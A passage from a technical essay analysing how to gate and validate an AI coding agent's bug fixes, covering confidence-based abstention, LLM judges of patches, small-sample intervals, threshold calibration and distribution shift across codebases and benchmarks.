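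The paper doesn't report how many of the accepted bugs the agent could fix, but the number can be calculated from the percentages given for the longer prompt. The agent fixed 27.01% of all bugs (47 of 174) and 44.74% of accepted bugs (17 of 38) at least once in 20 attempts. The other 21 accepted bugs are 16.5% of the 127 that the agent never fixed, which matches the reported false-positive rate. The single-attempt success rates also correspond to whole numbers of runs.

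| Derived from the reported percentages | Accepted | Declined | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed at least once in 20 attempts | 17 | 30 | 47 |
| Bugs never fixed | 21 | 106 | 127 |
| All bugs | 38 | 136 | 174 |
| Successful runs | 160 of 760 | 233 of 2,720 | 393 of 3,480 |
| Success rate of a single attempt | 21.1% | 8.6% | 11.3% |

The paper's funnel figure shows 39 accepted bugs instead of 38. The correct number is probably 38, because no whole number of fixable bugs out of 39 comes to 44.74%.

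Coverage is therefore about 22%, and selective risk falls only from 0.89 to 0.79. The gate would save 78% of the computing by declining 136 bugs, but those include 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent could fix.

The gate performs better than chance. Of the 38 bugs it accepted, 17 were fixable. A random choice of 38 would include about ten fixable bugs, and 17 or more less than 1% of the time. Under the normal model used earlier for agents' own estimates, accepting 36% of the fixable bugs and 17% of the others corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 for predicting whether any of 20 attempts succeeds.

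A better gate could avoid much of the remaining risk. The agent succeeded in 42% of its runs on the 47 fixable bugs, so a gate that accepted the 38 bugs with the highest recorded success rates would have a success rate of at least 42%. The rate could be at most 51% (384 successes in 760 runs), because each of the nine fixable bugs left out had at least one success. The lowest possible risk at this coverage is therefore between 0.49 and 0.58. The real gate achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible reduction in risk.

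The agent often fixed the 30 missed bugs, succeeding in 233 of 600 runs (39%), compared with 47% for the 17 fixable bugs that the gate accepted. In the earlier cost example, an attempt was worthwhile when π was above 0.29, so a team with those costs should have attempted many of the bugs that this gate declined. One attempt at each accepted bug would still lose money, about 10 per bug, compared with about 21 per bug for attempting all 174.

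### Counting success after filtering

Cambronero and colleagues measure both filters with a quantity they call filtered success@k. For a bug with n surviving patches, of which c are right, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the bugs that still have a patch. Here C counts combinations, as before. The result is the chance that at least one of k patches, drawn at random from the survivors, is right. If four patches survive for a bug and one is right, the value is 25% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 2.

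With k = 1, filtered success is one minus selective risk, except that it weights every bug equally, no matter how many patches the bug has. Neither measure counts anything the filters removed.

### Judging the finished patches

On the same 174 bugs, an average of 14% of each bug's patches were correct after filtering with only the build and regression tests. Cambronero and colleagues then compared three ways of using the judging model's output.

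| Patches shown | Right, with a fix specification | Right, without one |
|---|---|---|
| All that pass the build and regression tests | 14% | 14% |
| Those the model judges correct | 16% | 14% |
| The top quarter by confidence score | 21% | 16% |
| The top tenth by confidence score | 29% | 22% |

Without a specification, the judging model read the full log of the run and approved nearly everything, including 93% of the wrong patches that reached it. With the specification, it approved 42% of the wrong patches and 76% of the right ones. The paper's text gives lower false-positive rates, 64% and 28%, possibly because those rates are calculated over all wrong patches, including those that earlier tests had removed.

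The specification can be wrong in the same way as the patch. In one example, the fix was supposed to change how an app displayed amounts of money only when a customer spent reward points. The agent changed a constant that affected every amount, which also removed decimals that should have stayed. The specification named the right method but didn't limit the change to reward points, so the judge approved the patch.

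In another example, a function had to recognise a particular type of test run. The agent guessed the wrong data field for identifying it, and the specification used the same wrong field. The same model produces both the patch and the specification, and the specification is based on the files the agent edited, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than an independent check.

Strict validation settings withhold many good patches. If every patch the agent produced passed the hidden test, a randomly chosen patch would have a 54% chance of being shown using the verdict alone, 36% with the top-quarter cutoff, and 16% with the top-tenth cutoff.

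### Why validation uses percentiles

The confidence score is zero when the verdict is negative. Otherwise, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of its response. The score therefore partly reflects how predictable the wording of the explanation was, and it isn't the probability that the patch is correct. In the paper's examples, the two wrong patches scored 0.63 and 0.60 and a correct one scored 0.65, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have accepted all three.

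A percentile cutoff only requires ranking the patches, so the team doesn't have to interpret these numbers. It also lets a team with limited time choose how many patches to review. But the system needs a batch of scored patches to find the top tenth. If patches arrive one at a time, the team has to wait for a batch or use a cutoff from earlier patches, which is again a fixed threshold.

Cambronero and colleagues also chose percentiles to protect against drift in the scores when the model or the mix of bugs changes. This stabilizes only the share of patches shown, so a rule that shows the top tenth of each batch will still do so when all of those patches are wrong.

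The judge's accuracy can also change with the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judging models the patches from 35 agent submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. Hidden tests determined which patches counted as failed, so part of the trend could come from correct patches that the tests rejected. If the trend is real, a team that upgrades its agent should remeasure the judge's error rate.

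### The two filters together

In the combined system, validation only sees patches for the 38 bugs that passed the gate.

| Filters applied | Bugs with a patch left | Share of the 174 bugs | Patches that are right | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 100% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Gate | 38 | 22% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Gate and positive verdict | 33 | 19% | 29% | 0.71 |
| Gate and top-quarter cutoff | 25 | 14% | 35% | 0.65 |
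| Gate and top-tenth cutoff | 12 | 7% | 53% | 0.47 |

The first two rows count every run, including those that produced no patch. Leaving out the empty runs raises the gate's 21% to about 24%. This probably explains the 13-point gain reported for abstention in the paper's abstract, since the like-for-like gain is just under 10 points. The abstract gives a combined gain of 39 points, the difference between 53% and the 14% for build and regression tests alone. The abstract by Cambronero and colleagues on Google's research site gives 29 points.

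These gains affect whether a patch is worth reviewing. Once a patch exists, the cost of the run is already spent, so at the earlier costs, reviewing the patch is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct (30/120). Patches filtered only by the gate average just under 25%, while those from all three combined settings average above it. The team still has to recover the cost of running the agent on all 38 bugs.

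The judging model also reads the bug report, so it could take the bug's difficulty into account without the gate. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that the gate still helps at this stage because its score reflects the quality of the report, whereas a model readily accepts a patch as correct once it sees one.

A rough calculation suggests that the two filters use different information. The gate raises the success rate from 11.29% to 21.05%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.1. If the judge's errors are unrelated to what the gate detects, the gate should multiply the odds by the same factor at every validation setting.

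| Validation setting | Right with validation alone | Predicted with the gate added | Observed with the gate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict | 16% | 29% | 29% |
| Top quarter | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| Top tenth | 29% | 46% | 53% |

The first two predictions are almost exact. The judge therefore seems to make little use of the evidence about difficulty in the bug report, and the gate adds that information. The third prediction is seven points too low, but with only 12 bugs that difference could easily be chance.

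### How much 12 bugs can establish

A change in the outcome of one bug out of 12 would move the success rate by about eight points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars, based on the normal distribution, are too narrow for samples this small. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in N cases, the Wilson interval at 95% confidence is

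(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

Wilson intervals also performed well in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). On real evaluation data with 15 cases, they contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 86% for intervals from bootstrapping, a common method that resamples the data.

Treating each bug as one case gives an interval of 28% to 77% for the 53% result and 19% to 55% for the 35% result, which comes from 25 bugs. These intervals are somewhat too wide if several patches survive for each bug, because averaging over patches removes some of the randomness. Even so, the data can't show that the strictest setting is better than the middle one. They do suggest that the strictest setting is better than showing reviewers everything, since the 11% result for showing everything is far below the strictest setting's interval.

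The sample is also too small for the kind of guarantee described earlier. Certifying a selective risk below 20% requires 14 accepted cases without a failure, so 12 bugs would not be enough even if every patch were correct.

The tested bugs were easier to work with than those in an ordinary backlog. Cambronero and colleagues excluded bugs whose reports included screenshots and bugs whose fixes had at least 150 lines or many dependent tests. An ordinary backlog contains all of these, so the agent's base rate there could be lower than 11%.

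### Crashes and sanitizer reports

Cambronero and colleagues tested validation, but not abstention, on two sets of bugs reported by automated tools. They assumed these bugs were all good candidates for repair because the reports include a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed) or a test that reproduces the problem.

The assumption should be tested separately. In an earlier study by Rondon and colleagues, the Passerine agent produced a correct patch for 62% of bugs reported by sanitizers, which are tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. It did so for only 24% of another machine-reported type, tests that fail when run in a certain order. Passerine used an older model, but the gap shows that a detailed report doesn't make a bug easy to fix.

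The first set contained 198 null pointer exceptions, crashes that occur when a Java program uses an object that doesn't exist. The agent tried to fix these bugs in live use while they were still open, making up to five attempts at each. The live system grouped patches that differed only in details such as variable names, then sent a reviewer the most common patch for each bug. For the evaluation, the code's owners or the paper's authors judged whether each patch was acceptable.

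Among patches that passed the build and regression tests, 38% were acceptable. Filtering by the model's verdict alone raised this rate only slightly, but the top-quarter cutoff raised it to 46% and the top-tenth cutoff to 62%.

The second set contained 50 sanitizer bugs, each with a reproduction test. Only half of the patches that passed this test were correct when the authors compared them with the real fix. Validation with the top-tenth cutoff raised this share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one.

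On these bugs, four randomly chosen patches that passed the reproduction test had a 74% chance of including a correct one, which was higher than with validation. But the reviewer has to read four patches instead of one, so the choice depends on how valuable a fix is compared with the effort of reading the extra patches.

Validation gave no real improvement on the two largest categories, 17 data races and 13 uses of uninitialised values. A data race occurs when two parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that an agent can stop the race by adding a lock, which passes the test and the judge, but the lock may cover so much code that a Google developer would reject the patch.

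### Does the 0.5 threshold need calibrated scores?

Cambronero and colleagues want the score to approximate the chance that one attempt succeeds, but they don't treat calibration as essential. Their formal goal for the gate is only that accepted bugs have a higher average π than the whole set. Their score met this goal, and any score that ranks bugs well enough can do so with a suitable cutoff.

They give two reasons for choosing 0.5. The first is that it worked well on a separate development set, where 44% of accepted bugs were fixable and the gate accepted 41% of the fixable ones. On the 174 test bugs those figures were 45% and 36%, so the cutoff also worked well on new bugs from the same company. This reason doesn't depend on calibration, because a cutoff tuned on recorded outcomes can be any number.

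Their second reason is that 0.5 selects bugs the agent is predicted to be more likely to fix than not. This does require calibrated scores, and the results show they aren't calibrated. If they were calibrated for single attempts, attempts on accepted bugs would succeed at least half the time, but only 21% did. Even with 20 attempts per bug, the agent fixed only 45% of the accepted bugs. A team also couldn't replace 0.5 with a threshold based on its own costs. With the earlier threshold of 0.29, the gate would accept every bug it accepts now and probably many more, even though attempting the bugs it accepts now already loses money on average.

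The paper compares the predicted probabilities with the observed success rates using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of numbers would have to move to match the other. The distance was 0.363 with the shorter prompt and 0.126 with the guidelines. This comparison doesn't establish calibration, because it measures the distance between the two distributions as a whole, without matching each prediction to its own bug. Assigning the observed success rates to the bugs at random would give a distance of zero, but the resulting scores would be useless.

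The guidelines lowered most of the scores, which also complicates comparing the two prompts at a fixed cutoff. The shorter prompt spread its scores more evenly between 0 and 1, so it probably put more bugs above 0.5. Some of the improvement from 16.81% to 21.05% could therefore come from accepting fewer bugs. The paper's precision-recall curves are a fairer test because they compare the prompts across all cutoffs, and they show that the guidelines still helped over a range of cutoffs. A team that changes the prompt or the scoring model would need to choose the cutoff again, using bugs with known outcomes.

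## What a change of codebase does to scores, thresholds and guarantees

Google's cutoff of 0.5 worked about as well on the test bugs as on the development set, but both sets came from the same company. A team that fits a gate on one codebase and uses it on another faces distribution shift, meaning that the new bugs differ from those used to develop the score and threshold. The guaranteed-risk procedure described earlier assumes there is no such shift. So does most research on selective classification, as Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*.

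Let x be a bug's features, such as the content of its report, and let y be the outcome of an attempt. Three kinds of change are possible:

- **The mix of bugs.** Some kinds of bug become more common, but a bug with given features has the same chance of success as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not.
- **The base rate.** Successes become rarer or more common, but the reports on fixable bugs look the same as before, and so do the reports on unfixable ones. This is label shift, because p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not.
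- **The relation between features and success.** A report that names a file might point to an easy bug in one codebase and a hard one in another.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a pneumonia outbreak, during which more patients with a cough have the disease but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. They also note that correcting a predictor from unlabelled new data requires an assumption about what stays the same.

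| What changes | Ranking | Calibration | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of bugs | Order stays right, though AUROC can move | Holds if the score reflects everything relevant | Still right for a fixed cost, but coverage and average risk change |
| Base rate | Unchanged | All scores too high, or all too low | Wrong for costs and for a permitted risk |
| Relation between features and success | Can weaken or reverse | Can fail in any direction | Can fail in any direction |

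### A different mix of bugs

An earlier example had 40 cases with a 10% chance of error and 60 with a 30% chance. To keep the average risk at 20%, the gate accepted all the safer cases and two thirds of the others. Suppose a new codebase has 10 safer cases and 90 riskier ones. The same gate accepts 10 + 60 = 70 cases, with 1 + 18 = 19 expected errors, so its selective risk is 27%.

The scores in this example are still correct, but the threshold fails because the team had tuned it to the old mix. A threshold from Chow's rule would still work. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the gate still accepts only the safer cases, at a risk of 10%, although its coverage falls from 40% to 10%.

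Real scores omit some of the factors that affect success, so a change in the mix of bugs can also ruin calibration. Suppose the bugs scored 0.5 are half display bugs, which the agent fixes 70% of the time, and half concurrency bugs, which it fixes 30% of the time. If concurrency bugs make up 80% of that group in the new codebase, then at the same fix rates the agent will fix 38% of the group rather than 50%.

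*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measures how a shift in difficulty affects error rates on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers chose a threshold for a 10% risk on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard and only one-sixth easy. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for one model and 32% for another. Without the shift, those figures were 11% and 9%, still above the intended 5%, perhaps partly because the method searches up to 100 thresholds without correcting for the search.

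The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the two failure rates were 31% and 36%. A separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced both to 2%. A team could also set a separate threshold for each type of bug, but it would need enough labelled cases of every type, and the researchers required at least 30 per group.

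### A different base rate

Under label shift, the correction is exact. It is easiest to write with odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). If a_old and a_new are the two base rates, then

new odds = old odds × [a_new / (1 − a_new)] / [a_old / (1 − a_old)].

Suppose a team calibrated a score on a codebase where the agent fixes 27% of bugs, and now uses it on one where the agent fixes 10%. The correction multiplies the odds by (0.10/0.90) / (0.27/0.73), or 0.30. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.30 and the new probability is 23%.

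| Old score | Chance of success in the new codebase |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order. AUROC also stays the same, because it compares the scores of successes with those of failures, and the distribution of scores within each group hasn't changed, so a team that monitored only AUROC would see no problem.

The same threshold, however, can give a much higher selective risk in a new codebase. Under the normal model used earlier, with an AUROC of 0.72, a threshold of 0.5 gives a selective risk of 40% in the old codebase and 69% in the new one, where most repairs of accepted bugs therefore fail.

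A threshold based on costs fares no better. The next table applies the earlier cost threshold of 0.29 to 1,000 bugs.

| | Bugs accepted | Bugs fixed | Selective risk | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old codebase | 379 | 165 | 57% | 6,500 |
| New codebase, scores uncorrected | 326 | 61 | 81% | −4,100 |
| New codebase, scores corrected | 32 | 12 | 63% | 300 |

Correcting the scores turns a loss into a small gain, mostly because the gate then declines nearly every bug. The correction can't make the gate as useful as it was on the original codebase, because fewer bugs are worth attempting and the score doesn't identify them any better.

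Label shift may not describe bug repair well. Lipton and colleagues associate it with problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The outcome of a repair doesn't cause the bug report. The fault's difficulty may influence both, so the label shift assumption could hold roughly, but a team would have to check it.

A lower base rate isn't evidence of label shift, since a change in the mix of cases can also lower it. In the example with safer and riskier cases, the overall success rate fell from 78% to 72% while the correct scores stayed at 0.9 and 0.7. Applying the formula there would lower the scores to 0.87 and 0.63 and leave them miscalibrated.

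### A different relation between features and success

Suppose each of two codebases has 100 bugs, and 50 of the reports in each name a file.

| | Old codebase | New codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when the report names a file | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate when it does not | 20% | 60% |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| AUROC of a score that favours named files | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Selective risk when accepting only those reports | 40% | 80% |

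The ranking of bugs could reverse if people in the old codebase name a file when they have found the fault, while in the new one a tool adds a file name to its reports on obscure crashes. If the two sets of reports have the same mix of features and the same overall success rate, you couldn't detect the reversal from unlabelled bugs or from that rate.

The team could detect this change from new outcomes. In 20 attempts on bugs whose reports name a file, it would expect 12 successes under the old relation and four under the new one. Smaller changes take many more attempts to detect. If the success rate fell from 60% to 50%, the team would need about 190 attempts to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

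### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Needed from the new codebase | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | The base rate, or many unlabelled bugs | How reports on fixable and unfixable bugs look |
| Platt scaling | Bugs with known outcomes | The order of the bugs |
| Importance weighting and weighted conformal methods for a new mix | Unlabelled bugs | The chance of success for given features |
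| Percentile cutoff | Unlabelled bugs | Nothing, but it controls only coverage |

**Prior correction** is the odds formula above. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a general version and a way to use it when the new base rate is unknown. The procedure takes the old base rate as its first estimate, uses it to correct every score on the new cases, and takes the average corrected score as the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles.

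One test used artificial data with two classes and a classifier trained on equal numbers of each. When the true share of one class fell to 10%, the procedure for estimating class shares gave 14.7%. Correcting the classifier's outputs with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

The procedure needs calibrated scores, so Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, calibrate on held-out old data before estimating the new base rate. With two classes, their main calibration method is the same as Platt scaling. On image datasets, calibrating and then estimating the base rate generally matched or beat newer methods that require retraining the model. Google's gate is uncalibrated, so it would need the calibration step first.

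Lipton and colleagues estimate the new base rate in a way that doesn't require calibration. If a gate accepts a share t of successes and a share u of failures, and these shares carry over, then

a_new = (new coverage − u) / (t − u).

In the example with a cost threshold of 0.29, t is 0.61, u is 0.29 and the new coverage is 0.33, which gives a base rate of 10% when calculated from the unrounded values. Because the score is weak, t and u are close together, so small errors in coverage cause large errors in the estimated base rate. With 200 unlabelled bugs, the standard error of that estimate is about 10 percentage points, about the same as from running the agent on ten randomly chosen bugs. The iterative procedure uses the whole range of scores and should do somewhat better, but for a weak gate a few attempts are more useful than a large unlabelled backlog.

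A change in coverage can also warn of a shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how much coverage should vary at a fixed threshold if nothing has changed, and treats a larger change as evidence of a shift. This warning would be weak in the cost example. Coverage falls only from 38% to 33%, which could easily be chance with 200 bugs, while selective risk rises from 57% to 81%. In the example with named files, coverage doesn't change.

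A team can refit Platt scaling on a small set of outcomes from the new codebase. If its input is the log-odds of the old score, prior correction is the special case with a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 0.30, or about −1.2. Fitting both the slope and the intercept also allows for a score that has become less informative, which gives a slope below 1. A negative slope would mean the ranking has reversed.

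A small number of labels makes the fit imprecise. At a base rate of 10%, 50 attempts produce about five successes. Even if the team fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, the 95% interval for the success probability of a bug with an old score of 0.5 runs from roughly 10% to 44%. The cost threshold of 0.29 is well inside that range. Platt scaling also can only preserve the ranking of bugs or reverse it completely, so it can't correct the ranking when only one feature has lost its meaning.

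**Importance weighting** corrects for a change in the mix of cases. Each old case is weighted by its type's share of the new codebase divided by that type's share of the old one. In the example with safer and riskier cases, the safer ones fall from 40% to 10% and get a weight of 0.25, while the riskier ones rise from 60% to 90% and get a weight of 1.5. The weighted risk of the old gate is (0.25 × 4 + 1.5 × 12) / (0.25 × 40 + 1.5 × 40), or 27%. This is the correct risk for the new codebase, and the team calculated it without any new outcomes.

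Weighting reduces the amount of useful data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb that estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 100 weighted old cases are as useful as about 73 unweighted ones. If half the new bugs are of a kind that made up only 5% of the old ones, that number falls to 19. If the old data contain no bugs of that kind, weighting can't correct for their absence.

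**Weighted conformal methods** use the same weights to restore a guarantee. Conformal methods use past outcomes to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee normally depends on past and future cases being interchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weights that preserve it when the mix of cases changes, if the weights are known exactly. For a change of base rate, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) estimates the weights from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones.

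Such a guarantee applies to all bugs as a group, but a gate needs one for the bugs it accepts. If the sets are right for 90% of bugs and the gate accepts only 5%, the sets could be wrong for every accepted bug without violating the guarantee. A team that knows the weights could instead keep each old case with a probability proportional to its weight and run the guaranteed-risk procedure on the cases it keeps. In the example, it would keep all 60 riskier cases and about seven of the 40 safer ones.

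**A percentile cutoff**, such as accepting the top 10%, needs only a sample of scored bugs from the new codebase. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows that with n unlabelled cases, the chance that true coverage falls short of the target by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). For 200 bugs and a shortfall of 10 percentage points, that chance is under 2%.

Selective risk has no such bound. In the base-rate example, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 9.6% of the old bugs at a risk of 40%. Keeping coverage at 9.6% in the new codebase raises the risk to 72%, compared with 69% if the threshold stays at 0.5. A fixed threshold at least declines more bugs when they become harder.

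None of these methods can correct for a changed relation between features and success without new outcomes. Prior correction and weighting both use old outcomes to estimate success on new bugs, and a percentile cutoff keeps the old ranking. In the example with named files, the estimated base rate and all the weights would stay the same, so each method would leave the reversed gate in place.

### How many new labels a threshold needs

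*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* also tested moving a threshold from one multiple-choice benchmark to another, with a permitted risk of 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the old benchmark's threshold accepted 29% of the new benchmark's questions, and importance weighting raised this to 38%. Using labelled questions from the new benchmark soon worked better than importance weighting.

| Labelled questions from the new benchmark | Coverage using only those | Coverage using old and new together |
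|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

The old benchmark was harder than the new one, so its threshold was too strict and reduced coverage. If a gate moved to a harder codebase, its threshold would be too lenient, which is the more dangerous error. With more than 50 labels, adding the old data made the result worse. A repair agent needs 100 attempts to collect 100 labels, half of a 200-bug backlog.

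Changing the prompt can have a similar effect even when the questions stay the same. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, the error rate was 20.3%, twice the permitted risk. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style made almost no difference, so a team can't tell from the size of an edit whether it needs to recalibrate.

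### Results on question answering and other tasks

The best-known early study is *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020). They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on equal numbers of such questions and questions from another dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

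The difference in calibration damaged the ranking because the mixed test set put both kinds of question in one list. When the test set contained only one kind, ranking questions by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well as using a separately trained predictor. A company that ranks bugs from several codebases for one group of reviewers would have the same problem. The reviewers could get too many bugs from the hardest codebase even if the score ordered the bugs well within each codebase.

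Kamath and colleagues then trained a small predictor of the model's errors, using the model's confidence and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They compared how many questions each method could answer at 80% accuracy.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 48% |
| Predictor trained on familiar questions | 54% |
| Predictor also trained on a third dataset | 56% |
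| Perfect ranking | 75% |

The third dataset differed from the test dataset, so experience with one unfamiliar source helped a little with another. It helped most when the two were similar, such as two collections of trivia questions based on web snippets. Faulty labels also affected the results. In one sample of 100 confident errors, 62 were acceptable answers that the benchmark had marked wrong.

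Later work found that such gains are unreliable. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) compared several methods on familiar, unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs. None was consistently and considerably better than the model's own confidence on all three.

Fisch and colleagues instead built a gate that declines cases where the model's stated probability is likely to be inaccurate, even if its answer is probably right. To prepare the gate for shifts, they altered the training data in many ways and trained it to reduce calibration error among accepted cases. In one experiment, where the model predicted lung cancer from scans, they simulated shifts by varying how much each of 33 hospitals contributed to the data, then tested the gate on patients from another hospital. Calibration error among accepted cases was lower than with ordinary confidence-based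 selection.

A researcher with bugs from many repositories could vary the share from each repository in the same way. But the method depends on simulating shifts that resemble the real one, and Fisch and colleagues warn that this can be difficult. This kind of calibrated gate would also accept a bug with only a 5% estimated chance of success if the estimate were reliable, so the team would still need a cost threshold.

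A correction to a language model's confidence scores can improve calibration on new data while hardly improving ranking. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted such a correction on one set of questions and applied it to another. On average, the correction reduced the expected calibration error by 13.88 points but raised AUROC by only 0.24 points. It transferred less well to and from a dataset about obscure people and things.

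The size of the shift can matter more than the choice of score. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small models that find names in financial text. On familiar text, accepting the most confident 40% of sentences cut the error rate from 34.3% to below 2%. On moderately different text, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only at low coverage. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores isolated a usefully large group of error-free sentences.

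Training on varied sources seems to help when the model being evaluated changes. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct. Training it on answers from several models instead of one raised its AUROC on unseen models by 0.12 to 0.21. However, this predictor scores finished answers, not bugs an agent has yet to attempt.

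## Results on unseen repositories, unseen benchmarks and newer agents

Several studies have measured how well a score ranks coding tasks from repositories or benchmarks outside its training data, and how far one agent's results apply to another. Far fewer have tested whether a threshold still works when the repository, benchmark or agent changes.

### Unseen repositories

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to predict the outcomes of 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks from the issue text alone. They put all the tasks from a repository in the same fold, so every test task came from a repository that was new to the predictor. Their first predictor used eight simple features, such as the length of the text and whether it contained code blocks, error messages or file paths, and had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.57. Their second used an embedding of the issue text and had an AUROC of 0.62.

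In the earlier example of choosing 50 of 200 bugs, using a predictor with an AUROC of 0.57 would give about 18 fixes, three more than choosing at random.

The predicted probabilities were hardly better than always forecasting the base rate. Srinivasan and colleagues measured them with log loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. About 48% of these runs succeeded, so always forecasting 48% gives a log loss of 0.69. The predictor using the eight features also had a log loss of 0.69, and the one using the embedding had 0.67.

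Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same runs but held out tasks instead of whole repositories, so their predictors could learn from other tasks in the same repositories as the test tasks.

| Information used before the run | Test repositories | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features of the issue text | Unseen | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Embedding of the issue text | Unseen | 0.62 |
| Word frequencies and the repository's name | Possibly familiar | 0.616 |
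| Features from EarlyEval, a published monitor | Possibly familiar | Up to 0.72 |

The gap between 0.62 and 0.72 could come from testing on unseen repositories, or EarlyEval's features could be better. The third row suggests that familiarity with a repository may help little, since a predictor given the repository's name did no better than the embedding did on unseen repositories. Measuring the effect of unseen repositories would require testing the same predictor with both ways of splitting the tasks.

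A team with hundreds of recorded attempts on its own code might gain much more from the predictors in the last two rows than these data show. The 6,306 tasks come from 1,823 repositories, about 3.5 each on average, so even those predictors had few examples from any one codebase.

A pooled AUROC may also be too optimistic for a team with a single codebase, because part of it comes from telling repositories apart. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this with a predictor that also used the first 20,000 tokens of each run. Its AUROC was 0.61 over all runs but 0.56 when they compared only different tasks from the same repository. The team's gate would have to compare tasks within one repository before the run starts, without access to those tokens.

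The signal can also disappear on unseen repositories. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to an issue. When they left out one repository at a time, a forecast made before the run had an AUROC of 0.481, slightly worse than chance. The runs covered only 12 repositories, and finding files is just one part of a repair.

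### Unseen benchmarks

A new benchmark can change the kind of task as well as the repository. Ge and colleagues fitted their difficulty predictor, which is based on item response theory, to three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth. They did this once with SWE-bench Pro as the fourth benchmark and once with GSO, where an agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's optimised version.

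| AUROC | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Task features, other tasks from the benchmark in training | 0.763 | 0.787 |
| Task features, benchmark unseen | 0.667 to 0.696 | 0.719 to 0.743 |
| Agents' success rates only, other tasks from the benchmark in training | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| Models' success rates only, benchmark unseen | 0.571 | 0.637 |

The figures with task features fell by 0.04 to 0.10. But the baselines, which use no information about individual tasks, also fell by about 0.08 on both benchmarks. Much of the drop may therefore come from poorer estimates of which agents are strong, and those estimates don't matter to a team choosing bugs for one agent.

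The best result on SWE-bench Pro was an AUROC of 0.696. Removing the effect of agents' ability with the rough method used earlier gives a single-agent AUROC of between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on how much of the ability estimates carried over. The same features gave about 0.69 when the training data included other SWE-bench Pro tasks, so the loss for one agent could be anything from almost nothing to 0.07. All these figures again rely on the reference patch and the tests.

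Embeddings seem to transfer less well than more general measures of difficulty. When the training data included the benchmark, Ge and colleagues got their best results by combining embeddings with a language model's ratings of each task. On an unseen benchmark, the ratings did better without the embeddings. Krsteski and Meyer found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty fell from 0.107 to 0.017 for embeddings, but only from 0.193 to 0.137 for features based on a model's uncertainty about each token. An embedding may mostly capture a task's subject and format, which may predict difficulty on only one benchmark.

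### Predicting failure rates as well as rankings

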